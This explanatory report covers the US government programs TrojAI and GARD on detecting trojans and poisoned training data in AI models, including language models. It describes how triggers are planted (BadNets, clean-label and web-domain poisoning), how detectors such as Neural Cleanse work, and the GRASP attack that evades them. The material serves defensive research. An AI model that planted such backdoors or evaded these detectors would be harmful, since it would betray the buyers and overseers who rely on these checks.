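# Government research programs on detecting trojans and poisoned data in AI models

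## Trojans, poisoned data and the agencies that fund work on them

A trojan is hidden behavior that someone has planted in an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern, phrase or situation. Since 2019, two US government research agencies have funded work on trojans and related attacks. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran TrojAI, a program to find trojans in finished models. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), its older counterpart in the Department of Defense, ran GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), which developed defenses against manipulated inputs, including manipulated training data.

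### Models, weights and the stop sign

Most of the models in question are neural networks, which are long calculations that turn an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each kind of road sign. The calculation runs in layers, and layer *i* takes the numbers *a*ᵢ₋₁ from the layer before it and computes *a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are fixed numbers and φ is a simple nonlinear function. The *w*ᵢ are called weights, and there are often millions or billions of them. A training algorithm goes through a large set of examples, each with a correct answer called its label, and adjusts the weights until the network's answers come close to the labels.

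A trained model is mostly a very large table of numbers, and reading the table doesn't reveal what the model will do. The usual check is to run the model on labeled examples that weren't used in training and count the correct answers. This check can expose only the errors that those examples provoke.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how an attacker can exploit this. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI program, credits *BadNets* as the first work to plant trojans in image classifiers. The main experiment in *BadNets* used 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers copied training pictures and pasted a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, onto the sign in each copy. They changed the labels on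 the copies from "stop" to "speed limit", then trained the network on the clean and altered pictures together.

On clean pictures, the three resulting networks averaged 87.1 to 90.2 percent accuracy, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0 percent for an honestly trained network, so a customer running an ordinary accuracy test would have had little reason to complain. The networks classified stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs 90 to 94 percent of the time. Researchers call the share of triggered inputs that produce the trojan behavior the attack success rate (ASR). Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. With only one sign, this is better read as a demonstration than as a measurement, but it showed that the trigger need not be a digital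 edit.

The researchers found three groups of neurons (single units of a layer) in the network that became active only when the sticker was present. Training had in effect built a small sticker detector within the sign classifier. This is encouraging for efforts to find trojans by inspection, since the planted behavior has to be stored somewhere in the weights. But the researchers, unlike an inspector, already knew the trigger and could compare the network's activity with and without it.

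The trojan also survived some retraining. Developers often adapt a published model to a new task by training it further, which costs much less than training one from scratch. *BadNets* tested this by keeping the early layers of a trojaned US network and retraining the final ones on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The sticker cut the new network's accuracy from 74.9 to 61.6 percent, while a network adapted from a clean US network dropped only from 72.7 to 70.2 percent. Multiplying the weights feeding the sticker-detecting neurons by 20 before handing the model over lowered accuracy on stickered signs to 45.1 percent, but also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3 percent.

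A stop sign with a sticky note on it became the standard illustration of a trojan trigger, and the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) opens with it. According to the announcement, a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or the trojan will activate during testing and be discovered. Ideally the attacker can also produce the trigger at will, but a natural feature can serve if it is present only when the attacker wants the model to fail. IARPA's program page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, with a trojan that makes it classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

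### Trojans, poisoning and adversarial examples

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. People confuse it with trojans, which are in the model itself, because poisoning is the most common way to plant one, as in *BadNets*. But an attacker who has the finished weights can plant a trojan by editing them directly, without touching the data. Poisoning can also simply make a model bad at its job, which an ordinary accuracy test would probably catch. The U.S. Army Research Office distinguished trojans from this broader class of poisoning attacks.

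In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters training examples but leaves their labels correct, so a person who checks each example against its label finds nothing wrong.

An adversarial example is an input that somebody alters at the time of use to fool a model whose training nobody tampered with. Adversarial examples are especially easy to confuse with trojans because both have been illustrated with a stop sign. In a press release that Space Daily reprinted as *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA cited an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's model took for a 45 mph speed-limit sign, which is nearly the same picture as the one in the TrojAI solicitation. An attacker making an adversarial example must search for a pattern that happens to fool a model trained normally, whereas an attacker planting a trojan picks any pattern in advance and trains the model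 to respond to it. The trojan's pattern can therefore be as inconspicuous as a sticky note.

Gu and colleagues made the same distinction, describing adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models. They also expected trojans to remain a problem even if adversarial examples were solved. They argued that a neural network is meant to recognize properties of inputs and treat inputs with those properties specially, so a trojan is consistent with how a network normally works.

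Detectors have difficulty distinguishing planted triggers from adversarial examples. If a detector finds a small patch that makes a model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, the patch could be a planted trigger or an adversarial example that the detector found by accident. The U.S. Army Research Office foresaw such false alarms in 2019 and planned for the evaluators to train the test models with published defenses against adversarial examples and to use triggers above a minimum size that worked across viewing angles and lighting conditions. Neither measure eliminated false positives, which Reese and colleagues call a major issue throughout the program. Many were plain classification errors unrelated to any attack, and the research teams had to write filters to screen them out.

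### The buyer's problem

*BadNets* describes a user who lacks the computing power to train a network, so she sends a design to a trainer. The trainer returns a set of weights, which she accepts if the network's accuracy on her own held-out examples is above some threshold. A competent attacker acting as the trainer will make sure the network passes this test.

TrojAI adopted this scenario almost unchanged. The program starts at delivery, when a buyer has a complete model, can't inspect the data behind it, and must decide whether to trust it. It starts there because the U.S. Army Research Office first considered protecting the training data and judged that impractical. Modern datasets can contain a billion examples, many of them crowdsourced, and developers often start from a model that a stranger has published online. The vendor may also be malicious, compromised or incompetent, and someone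 could alter the model in storage or on its way to the customer.

The rules therefore allowed a detector to examine the model's architecture, weights and code, run the model, and perhaps use a few clean examples of valid inputs. It would not get the training data, the training logs, or any input containing the trigger. The rules also barred comparing the model with a known clean copy and using any method that needed a person to make the final judgment. These conditions are arguably harder than those some real buyers face, since a government customer can sometimes demand records from its supplier, but they match the case of a model downloaded from a public repository.

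Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently turning up in the wild. Most public cases are demonstrations by researchers, such as PoisonGPT, a tampered language model with a name close enough to a legitimate one to trick people into downloading it. Criminals have uploaded models that carry malicious code, but this is conventional malware with no trigger. The TrojAI teams also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack. This is only modest evidence, because a detector that misses trojans would give the same result. The main reasons for the program are how easy the attack is and how much an attacker could gain as models are adopted in sensitive systems.

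Training a model in-house doesn't fully solve the problem either, because developers of large models collect text and images from the open web. Reese and colleagues describe research showing that an attacker can buy an expired internet domain that once hosted part of a public dataset and replace the original files with poisoned ones.

### Two programs and their participants

DARPA issued the first formal solicitation. DARPA (2019) scheduled a "proposers' day" to brief prospective bidders on February 6, 2019, and released the solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), six days later. The solicitation called for a 48-month program in three phases.

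IARPA had announced TrojAI in December 2018, according to Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019). The agency held its own proposers' day on February 26, 2019, and the Army Research Office issued the solicitation on its behalf on May 2. IARPA originally planned two years of work. Research began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended the program into a second phase, which covered more kinds of models and added work on mitigation. Mitigation means altering a suspect model, or filtering its inputs, to weaken a trojan while keeping normal performance. One reason for adding it was that owners may not want to discard a model on suspicion if it was expensive to train. The final report is dated January 23, 2026.

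TrojAI's researchers had to determine whether a finished model contained a trojan, while GARD's had to find ways to train and run models so that attempts to deceive them would fail. DARPA's solicitation for GARD covered both poisoned datasets and attacks at the time of use. The two programs overlapped little in practice. Reese and colleagues note that searching training data for poisoned examples was outside TrojAI's initial scope, apart from some limited exploration.

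Both agencies had separate teams build the defenses and test them. In TrojAI, the contracted research teams worked under four lead organizations: the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, the defense contractor Peraton, and the nonprofit research institute SRI International. University groups at Purdue, Indiana, Boston University and elsewhere did much of the research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, ran the tests and a public leaderboard. Its testing partners were the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sandia National Laboratories.

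DARPA kept a similar separation in GARD by barring any organization that won a contract to develop defenses from also winning the evaluation work. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams. DARPA, on its program page *GARD*, credits Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research with the program's public testbed and tools.

### Scoring a detector

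A TrojAI detector estimates the probability that a model contains a trojan. The buyer picks a threshold and rejects every model whose estimated probability is above it. The detection rate is the share of trojaned models that the buyer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that the buyer rejects.

Take an invented case with three trojaned and three clean models, in order of their scores:

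| Model | Truth | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | trojaned | 0.90 |
| B | trojaned | 0.70 |
| C | clean | 0.60 |
| D | trojaned | 0.40 |
| E | clean | 0.30 |
| F | clean | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.65, the buyer rejects A and B, for a detection rate of two thirds and no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches D as well but also rejects the clean model C, so the detection rate rises to 100 percent and the false-alarm rate to one third. The same detector can look cautious or aggressive depending on the threshold, which has nothing to do with how good the detector is.

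The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, so it doesn't require choosing one. It equals the probability that the detector gives a random trojaned model a higher score than a random clean one. In the example, the three trojaned and three clean models form nine pairs of one trojaned and one clean model. A and B each outscore all three clean models, and D outscores E and F but not C. The detector therefore ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUC of 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect ranking gives 1.0, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

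AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the table would leave it at 0.89, even though no model would then score above 0.5. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI switched its main measure to AUC partly for this reason. Early detectors often separated the models reasonably well but produced poorly calibrated probabilities, which worsened their results on the program's first measure.

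AUC also doesn't reflect how common trojans are, which matters a great deal to a buyer. Suppose a detector, at some threshold, catches 90 percent of trojaned models and raises false alarms on 10 percent of clean ones. If half of 1,000 models are trojaned, roughly the share in TrojAI's test sets, it flags 500 models, 450 of them correctly. The U.S. Army Research Office had also proposed tests in which only 2 percent of the models were trojaned. Among 1,000 models with that share, the same detector would flag 18 trojaned models and 98 clean ones, so fewer than one in six of its alarms would be correct.

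## How TrojAI built its test models and scored detectors

Trojaned models aren't being found in real-world use, so TrojAI had to make its own. In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020) described the evaluators' two jobs as building reference sets of models and running detectors on models that the detectors' developers had never seen. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 released models in 27 sets, with about half of the models trojaned. The models ranged from networks of a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

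### Building one test model

TrojAI ran as a series of rounds, each with its own task and set of models. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, every model in the first round, which dates from June 2020, sorted pictures of invented traffic signs into five classes. Software pasted the signs onto pictures of road scenes.

For each model, the evaluators chose one of three standard image classification architectures (ResNet50, Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121) and five signs from a pool of 600. They trained clean models on unaltered pictures. For trojaned models, they first chose a trigger, which in this round was a single-color polygon with 3 to 12 sides. They pasted the polygon onto the sign in some of the training pictures and changed the labels of those pictures to a target class. The polygon covered either about 6 or about 20 percent of the sign, and the altered pictures made up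 either about 10 or about 50 percent of the target class.

The software also varied the pictures in ways unrelated to the trojan. It added rain, fog and noise, flipped some pictures left to right, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and changed the apparent viewing angle. A network that hasn't learned to handle such variations makes errors that a detector can mistake for a trojan.

Each model was trained from random weights and then had to classify more than 99 percent of clean images correctly. The evaluators also set criteria for the attack success rate, since a model that has seen poisoned data but ignores the trigger is of little use as an example of a trojan. Each model that passed went into one of three sets. NIST published the training set, with the answers, for anyone developing a detector. It kept the test set on its own machines to score submissions and held the holdout set in reserve.

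By the third round, in December 2020, each trojaned training model was published with a folder of pictures with the trigger applied, an image of the trigger and a record of how the evaluators had made the model, according to NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*. A research team could therefore study known trojans closely while building a detector, but the detector would not have this material for the test models.

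Reese and colleagues list 28,235 leftover models that never reached a released set, more than the number released. Over half (15,464) came from a March 2021 round on sentiment classification, or judging whether a text is positive or negative. Another 5,469 came from a round on Android malware that released only 360 models. Some leftovers were extras from bulk training. Others fell short on accuracy or ASR, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025). The agency published the leftovers under that record with a warning that they might be poorly trained. The released trojans are a selected group, with the failures mostly removed. A careful attacker would probably discard failures too, but might keep a trojan that works only some of the time, and the main test sets are less informative about those.

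The evaluators also designed each round as an experiment on what makes a trojan hard to find. In the first round, they varied the model architecture, the size of the trigger and the share of poisoned pictures. NIST found no clear relationship between any of these factors and how well detectors scored.

The second round, in August 2020, was broader. NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* lists more than 20 architectures, tasks with 5 to 25 classes, and poisoning of as little as 1 percent of the target class. Some triggers were now color filters over the whole picture instead of polygons, so detectors could no longer rely on patterns specific to the first round's three architectures and one kind of trigger.

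### The full collection

Later rounds covered other kinds of models, and the evaluators adapted the poisoning to each. They inserted trigger words or phrases into text. For most of the malware classifiers, they used clean-label poisoning, adding the trigger to harmless files. Navigation agents learn from rewards instead of labeled examples, so the evaluators changed the reward whenever the trigger was present. The table adds up the sets that Reese and colleagues list, including two sets for mitigation.

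| Domain | Sets | Training | Test | Holdout | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Image classification | 6 | 4,694 | 1,060 | 1,036 | 6,790 |
| Object detection | 2 | 265 | 329 | 324 | 918 |
| Text, before large language models | 6 | 2,346 | 2,388 | 2,148 | 6,882 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 852 | 858 | 858 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning (navigation agents) | 4 | 588 | 662 | 662 | 1,912 |
| Large language models | 3 | 25 | 169 | 0 | 194 |
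| Total | 27 | 8,770 | 5,466 | 5,028 | 19,264 |

The large language model (LLM) sets contain only 1 percent of the models but take up a quarter of the collection's 3,259 gigabytes. Models in the first LLM set average nearly 13 gigabytes each, compared with about 170 kilobytes for a classifier for malicious PDF files, so making thousands of LLMs was impractical.

That first LLM set, from April 2024, had 12 test models. If six were trojaned and six clean, there would be only 36 pairs to rank, and a detector that assigned scores at random would get an AUC of 0.8 or better about once in 21 tries. The October 2024 LLM set, with 136 test models, supports much firmer conclusions. None of the LLM sets had a holdout set, so the program lacked its usual protection against lucky or overtuned detectors for the models that matter most today.

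### Choices that made detection easier or harder

The evaluators trained models from scratch, starting from random weights, whenever they had the resources. Otherwise, they fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. The choice of method greatly affected how well a trojan was hidden.

Suppose a hundred models begin as copies of one public model with weights *w*₀. After fine-tuning, each has weights *w*₀ + Δ, where Δ is usually small. A detector can learn *w*₀ and search for something odd in Δ. Models trained from scratch don't share starting weights, so two clean networks can do the same task equally well with completely different weights, and a trojan's effect is hard to pick out among such large differences.

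Fine-tuned models therefore suited weight analysis, which looks for trojans in the statistics of a model's weights without running the model. Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion, the other main approach, did better on models trained from scratch. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that activates a suspected trojan.

They describe training from scratch as both more challenging and more realistic. It does make weight analysis harder, but whether it is more realistic is debatable. In one of the program's attack scenarios, somebody downloads a public model, fine-tunes a trojan into it and uploads it again under a similar name. The victim of that attack has a fine-tuned model, and may well be able to find the original.

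Because of the cost of training larger models from scratch, TrojAI eventually built them by fine-tuning public models. The object detection rounds were among the first to start from public models, and every LLM round used fine-tuning. The models in the April 2024 round were versions of Llama 2, Meta's openly available language model, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024). Some of them used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For those models, NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* lists the base model and the add-on as separate files, so a detector received Δ directly. The clean models had also been fine-tuned, so the presence of an add-on did not by itself indicate a trojan.

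The number of training models also mattered. With many labeled examples, a team can train a second classifier to separate trojaned models from clean ones, and this classifier may rely on quirks of how the evaluators made them. NIST provided 1,000 training models in June 2020 and 1,656 in the sentiment classification round of March 2021. It repeated the sentiment task in April 2021 with 48 training models and 480 test models.

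Most later rounds had between 48 and about 300 training models, and the three LLM sets had 12, 11 and 2. The decline was uneven, and a March 2024 round on network traffic had 384, up from 48 in a nearly identical round the month before. But the evaluators deliberately reduced the number overall because they wanted detectors that could adapt to a new kind of model from very few examples. A buyer is unlikely to have a thousand similar models already labeled as clean or trojaned.

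Detectors can mistake ordinary errors and adversarial examples for trojans, so the evaluators had to treat them separately. The 99 percent accuracy requirement in the early image rounds dealt with many of the ordinary errors. The evaluators also put no more than four triggers in any model, partly because more could cause mistakes unrelated to the intended trojans.

In the third round, NIST added adversarial training to defend against adversarial examples. The training algorithm slightly changes the pixels in a batch of pictures in whatever direction most increases the network's error, then trains the network to give the right label anyway. NIST did this to 10 or 30 percent of a model's training batches. Depending on the model, each pixel could change by at most 4, 8 or 16 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

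Projected gradient descent, one of the two methods NIST used, makes the change in 2 to 16 small steps and recalculates the best direction at each one. Each step is twice the limit divided by the number of steps, so with a limit of 8 and eight steps, each step changes a pixel's value by 2. The algorithm pulls back any pixel that goes past the limit.

This was a partial remedy at best. It makes a network resistant to faint changes spread across a picture, but that doesn't guarantee resistance to the small, strongly colored patches that detectors often find when searching for triggers. This may be one reason false alarms persisted.

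### Running a detector on hidden models

Research teams submitted their detectors to be run on the test models, rather than receiving the models from NIST and sending back answers. Reese and colleagues explain that sending out the models would have allowed researchers to intervene by hand, or even solve the cases themselves, when the goal was an automatic tool.

A team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a single file called a container, then shared it with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's server looked for new submissions about every ten minutes. It copied each container into a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the hardware, and cut off its network access. This protected both the hidden models and a government system from code that NIST hadn't checked.

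Inside the virtual machine, the detector examined one model at a time and recorded the probability that it was poisoned. According to NIST's *Submission*, the server filled in 0.5 for any model without an answer, for instance because time had run out. It also suppressed the detector's logs, which might have leaked information about the hidden models to the team. The team received its score and a table of right and wrong calls at thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

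NIST's *System Architecture* gives a limit of 36 hours for a full evaluation, or seven and a half minutes per model for a test set of 288. Each virtual machine originally had a single graphics processor with 32 gigabytes of memory. These limits particularly constrain trigger inversion, which must run a model many times as it searches for a trigger and needs far more computation than weight analysis.

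A separate queue, the smoke test server, ran containers on a couple of published models so that teams could find bugs quickly. From the ninth round, NIST also required every container to have a mode for retraining itself on a new set of models, so that other people could use the detectors after the round ended.

Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, or about 60 times a month. This made it possible to overfit a detector to the test models without seeing them. A team could keep each change that improved its score, and after enough repetitions the detector would work better on those models than on others of the same kind.

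The evaluators used a holdout set as a check on this. They made it the same way as the test set, but teams couldn't use it to guide their changes. At first, NIST ran detectors on the holdout set when a round ended. Later, the program kept all rounds open, and the evaluators ran detectors on the set when they saw a need.

Even a good holdout score doesn't show that a detector would recognize a trojan that someone else made in a different way, because the holdout models came from the same process as the test models. NIST's *Results* warns that leaderboard scores apply only to the specific dataset and don't indicate a detector's general quality.

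### From cross-entropy to AUC

TrojAI's first main measure was cross-entropy. A detector gives each test model a probability *p* of being trojaned. The cross-entropy for that model is −ln *p* if it is trojaned and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is clean. The detector's score is the average over all test models, and lower is better.

A detector that always answers 0.5 has a cross-entropy of −ln 0.5, or 0.693, whether the model is trojaned or clean. An answer of 0.9 scores 0.105 if the model is trojaned and 2.303 if it is clean. An answer of 0.99 scores 0.010 if the model is trojaned and 4.605 if it is clean. An answer of exactly 1 for a clean model has, in principle, an infinite cross-entropy.

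NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives the first-round target as a score below 0.3465, which is half the score for always answering 0.5. A detector could just reach this target by giving the correct answer a probability of about 71 percent for every model.

By late July 2020, five containers from four teams had met the target on the test set, and NIST ran them on the holdout set. The best scored 0.225, with an AUC of 0.97. Another from the same team scored 0.233, and one from a second team scored 0.281. The other two missed the target, at 0.399 and 0.414, although both had AUCs of about 0.89. NIST concluded that the participants collectively hadn't overfit the test set. This is fair for the best detectors, but two of the four teams no longer met the target on new models. Chance could explain some of those misses, because the holdout set had only 100 models and the confidence intervals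 were about 0.12.

Errors in NIST's labels could also substantially worsen a detector's score under this measure. A software bug caused a few first-round models to be labeled as poisoned even though they contained no trigger, and NIST told participants that two of these were in the test set. A detector that correctly gave both a 1 percent chance of being trojaned would incur a loss of 4.605 on each. Over 100 models, that adds 0.092 to the average loss, more than a quarter of the target. The bug didn't affect the holdout set.

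The larger problem was that cross-entropy mixed up two abilities, telling trojaned models from clean ones and stating an appropriate level of confidence. Take an invented detector that makes the right call on 95 of 100 models and states the same confidence every time:

| Confidence in each call | Cross-entropy |
|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 0.9999 | 0.46 |

The detector gives the same yes-or-no answers in all four rows but misses NIST's target in the last one. Its developers could meet the target by capping its probabilities at 0.95, though this would not make it any better at finding trojans.

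Reese and colleagues recall that the TrojAI teams spent considerable time adjusting their probabilities and quickly learned to clip the extreme ones. After the switch to AUC, the teams could concentrate on separating trojaned models from clean ones. Mitigation rounds needed a different score, which combined the reduction in attack success rate with the accuracy the model kept.

The change had a drawback for users of the detectors. AUC measures how well a detector ranks models against each other, but a buyer with one model to judge has nothing to rank it against. That buyer needs either a calibrated probability or a well-chosen threshold, and a detector can have an excellent AUC without providing either.

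### What the tests left out

TrojAI tested only for trojans in a model's weights. An attacker can also hide behavior in the architecture, for example by altering a function that connects the network's layers. Reese and colleagues excluded these attacks because they are easier to discover. Most models use a well-known published architecture, so a buyer can compare the delivered network with the published design and ask the supplier to justify any difference. This argument is weaker when the supplier's architecture is private, because the buyer may have no published design to compare it with.

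The rule against human judgment also excluded methods in which a person checks a model's inputs and outputs for signs of a trojan. An organization worried about one important model would probably have an analyst examine it, and TrojAI's scores don't measure how well an analyst using a detector would do.

The rounds didn't test methods for finding poisoned examples in training data. The evaluators could have tested them, since they had poisoned the data for most of their trojaned models themselves, but TrojAI assumed that a model's buyer never sees its training data.

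## Image classifiers and object detectors: reconstructing the trigger

TrojAI's first four rounds used image classifiers, and many of the detectors submitted in those rounds used trigger inversion, the search for an input change that activates a trojan. Images suit this approach because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. An algorithm can calculate how a slight change in each pixel's brightness would affect the network's probability for a given class. These rates of change, called gradients, indicate which way to adjust each pixel to raise that probability. Text is harder to search this way because one word can't be changed gradually into another.

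### The smallest patch that works

Neural Cleanse, a method older than TrojAI's first round, is the usual baseline for this kind of search. It needs the network and some clean pictures, and it pastes the same patch onto each picture *x*:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*p*

The pattern *p* holds a color for every pixel, and the mask *m* holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and values in between blend the two. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ODSCAN*, give the quantity to minimize as

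*L*(*f*(*x*′), *t*) + Σ*m*

where *f* is the network, *t* is a target class, and *L* is a loss that grows as the network's probability for *t* falls. The second term adds up the mask, so it measures the size of the patch. Implementations usually multiply it by a constant to balance the two terms.

The search goes as follows:

1. Pick a class *t* and start with an arbitrary mask and pattern.
2. Paste the patch onto clean pictures from the other classes, then adjust the mask and pattern along their gradients to lower the total. The network's weights stay fixed.
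3. Repeat the second step until the network assigns nearly all the pictures to *t* and the mask has stopped shrinking, then record the mask's size.
4. Do the same for every other class, and check whether one mask is much smaller than the rest.

The fourth step is necessary because a large enough patch can make even a clean network assign pictures to any class. For example, covering a stop sign with a picture of a speed-limit sign would make the network classify it as a speed-limit sign. A trojan gives the network a shortcut to the attacker's target class, so the mask for that class should be unusually small.

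Neural Cleanse measures this with an anomaly index. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), the index is based on the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. The method multiplies this deviation by 1.4826, then divides the smallest mask's distance from the median by the result. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) gives the usual rule that an index above 2 indicates a trojan with 95 percent confidence.

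Suppose the masks for a five-class network cover 410, 380, 95, 430 and 400 pixels. The median is 400, and the distances from it are 10, 20, 305, 30 and 0, with a median of 20. The index for the third class is 305 / (1.4826 × 20), or about 10.3, so the method flags that class. If the third mask had covered 350 pixels, the index would have been 1.7 and the method would not have flagged the class. The 95 percent figure assumes that mask sizes on a clean network follow a bell curve, and five classes are too few to check that.

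*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that reconstructing a trigger this way amounts to finding the smallest adversarial patch. The method works only if planted triggers are smaller than the patches that fool a clean network, but an attacker can choose a large trigger. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* also found Neural Cleanse unstable in its experiments. Whether Neural Cleanse flagged a model could depend on the trigger's size, shape or pattern, and the patches it reconstructed often looked nothing like the real trigger.

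### Triggers that break the search

TrojAI's evaluators pasted polygons onto synthetic traffic signs in street scenes, then made some of the triggers work only under certain conditions. Each kind undermines something that a simple search takes for granted:

| Trigger | Condition | Assumption it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional | Works only on signs of one class | One patch works on pictures from every class |
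| Spatial-conditional | Works only in one part of the sign or background | The patch's position doesn't matter |
| Spectral-conditional | Works only in one color | A roughly similar patch is good enough |
| Color filter | Changes the whole picture, for example to sepia | The trigger is small and compact |

Reese and colleagues state the intended target only for the color filters, which they call Instagram triggers. The other entries follow from how the search works.

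To make a class-conditional trigger, the evaluators also pasted the polygon onto signs of other classes and left those labels correct, so the network had to learn the combination of sign and polygon rather than the polygon alone. Neural Cleanse averages its loss over pictures from all the other classes, so a patch that works on only one of them barely lowers the average. A detector can search each pair of source and target classes separately, but a 25-class network then needs 600 searches instead of 25. In the September 2022 round, some networks had 120 classes, which gives 14,280 pairs.

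A single class could also have two triggers with different targets. For example, a red polygon could make the model label class 2 images as class 3, while a blue one could make it label them as class 4. Finding either trigger is enough to detect the trojan, but a detector that averages over colors may miss both.

Color filters are also hard to reconstruct this way, because the mask and pattern can only blend each pixel toward a fixed color, whereas a filter changes each pixel according to its existing color. The nearest approximation is a faint tint over the entire picture, but that needs a mask slightly above zero everywhere, which the size penalty discourages.

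### Faster searches and fewer false alarms

A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts first worked on reducing the computation needed for the search. Its K-Arm detector switches between classes, running a few optimization steps on one and then choosing which to work on next according to how small each class's mask is and how quickly it has been shrinking. The choice is partly random, so a class with an unpromising start can still be chosen again.

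The rate of shrinking matters because size alone can be misleading early on. In one TrojAI model, the true target class had the smallest mask after a single turn, but in another, its mask was larger than many others until the fifth turn, when it stood out. K-Arm was slightly more accurate than Neural Cleanse and ABS, an earlier detector that looks for individual neurons that can change the network's answer, and it cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with them.

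The size penalty treats one compact patch and dozens of scattered specks alike if they cover the same area, but a physical trigger such as a sticker is in one piece. SRI International's TopoTrigger therefore adds a penalty for the number of separate pieces. It also runs the search several times and rewards patches whose shapes and colors differ from those already found, since the first patch that works may not be the planted one.

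TopoTrigger then passes its candidate patches to a second neural network, which classifies the model as trojaned or clean based on the patches' shape, color and number of pieces and how reliably they change the model's answers. This network is trained on models already labeled as trojaned or clean. Its accuracy rose by about 10 percent for every tenfold increase in the number of those models, which helped in TrojAI's early rounds, but making that many models takes a lot of computing.

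Many false alarms came from natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that clean models pick up in ordinary training. The Purdue team found them especially common in the August 2020 round, before the evaluators introduced adversarial training. To reduce these false alarms, the team built Ex-Ray, which compares a suspicious patch's effect inside the network with the normal difference between the two classes involved.

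Suppose a patch makes the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest group of neurons that distinguishes the two classes in clean pictures, so that swapping those neurons' activity between a stop sign and a speed-limit sign also swaps the network's classifications. It then does the same for stop signs with and without the patch. If the two groups largely overlap, the patch is only imitating features of a speed-limit sign, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. This improved the accuracy of ABS by 17 to 41 percent, Neural Cleanse by 25 percent and an SRI detector by 2 to 15 percent. An attacker could presumably evade Ex-Ray by building a trigger from the target class's own features.

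Other detectors do not assume that a trigger is a small patch of pixels. FeatureRE treats the activity in one of the network's inner layers as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. It relies on the observation that pictures with a trigger gather on a flat surface in this space, even when the trigger is a change of style that affects every pixel. It therefore searches for an input change that moves pictures onto such a surface.

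UNICORN adds a function that converts the picture into another representation, such as its spatial frequencies, where the trigger may be compact. It optimizes this function along with the mask and pattern. FeatureRE detected trojaned models with 93 percent accuracy, and UNICORN's reconstructed triggers worked on an average of 95.6 percent of inputs. Both results come from standard academic image datasets, so they don't show how well the methods would have worked on TrojAI's hidden models.

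SRI also applied inversion to models that answer questions about pictures. An attacker can build a trojan into such a model that activates only when a patch in the picture and a word in the question appear together, so searching for either one alone fails. SRI's TIJO detector searches for both at once, which raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92 on a set of models with these two-part triggers.

An attacker who anticipates trigger inversion can make it harder. A trojaned model often responds to a slightly altered trigger much as it does to the original, so the optimizer can find the trigger by gradually improving an approximation. TrojAI researchers developed an attack called GRASP, which changes the model's response around the trigger so that gradients no longer lead to it. GRASP evaded gradient-based detectors while the trojan kept working. As far as Reese and colleagues describe them, the models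 used for TrojAI's scores were not altered in this way, so the scores give little indication of how detectors would perform against such an attacker.

### Scores on the image-classification rounds

The table gives the trigger inversion results that Reese and colleagues list for the five image-classification detection rounds. Each entry is the AUC followed by the cross-entropy.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana University |
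|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2020 | 0.91 / 0.30 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 / 0.48 | – |

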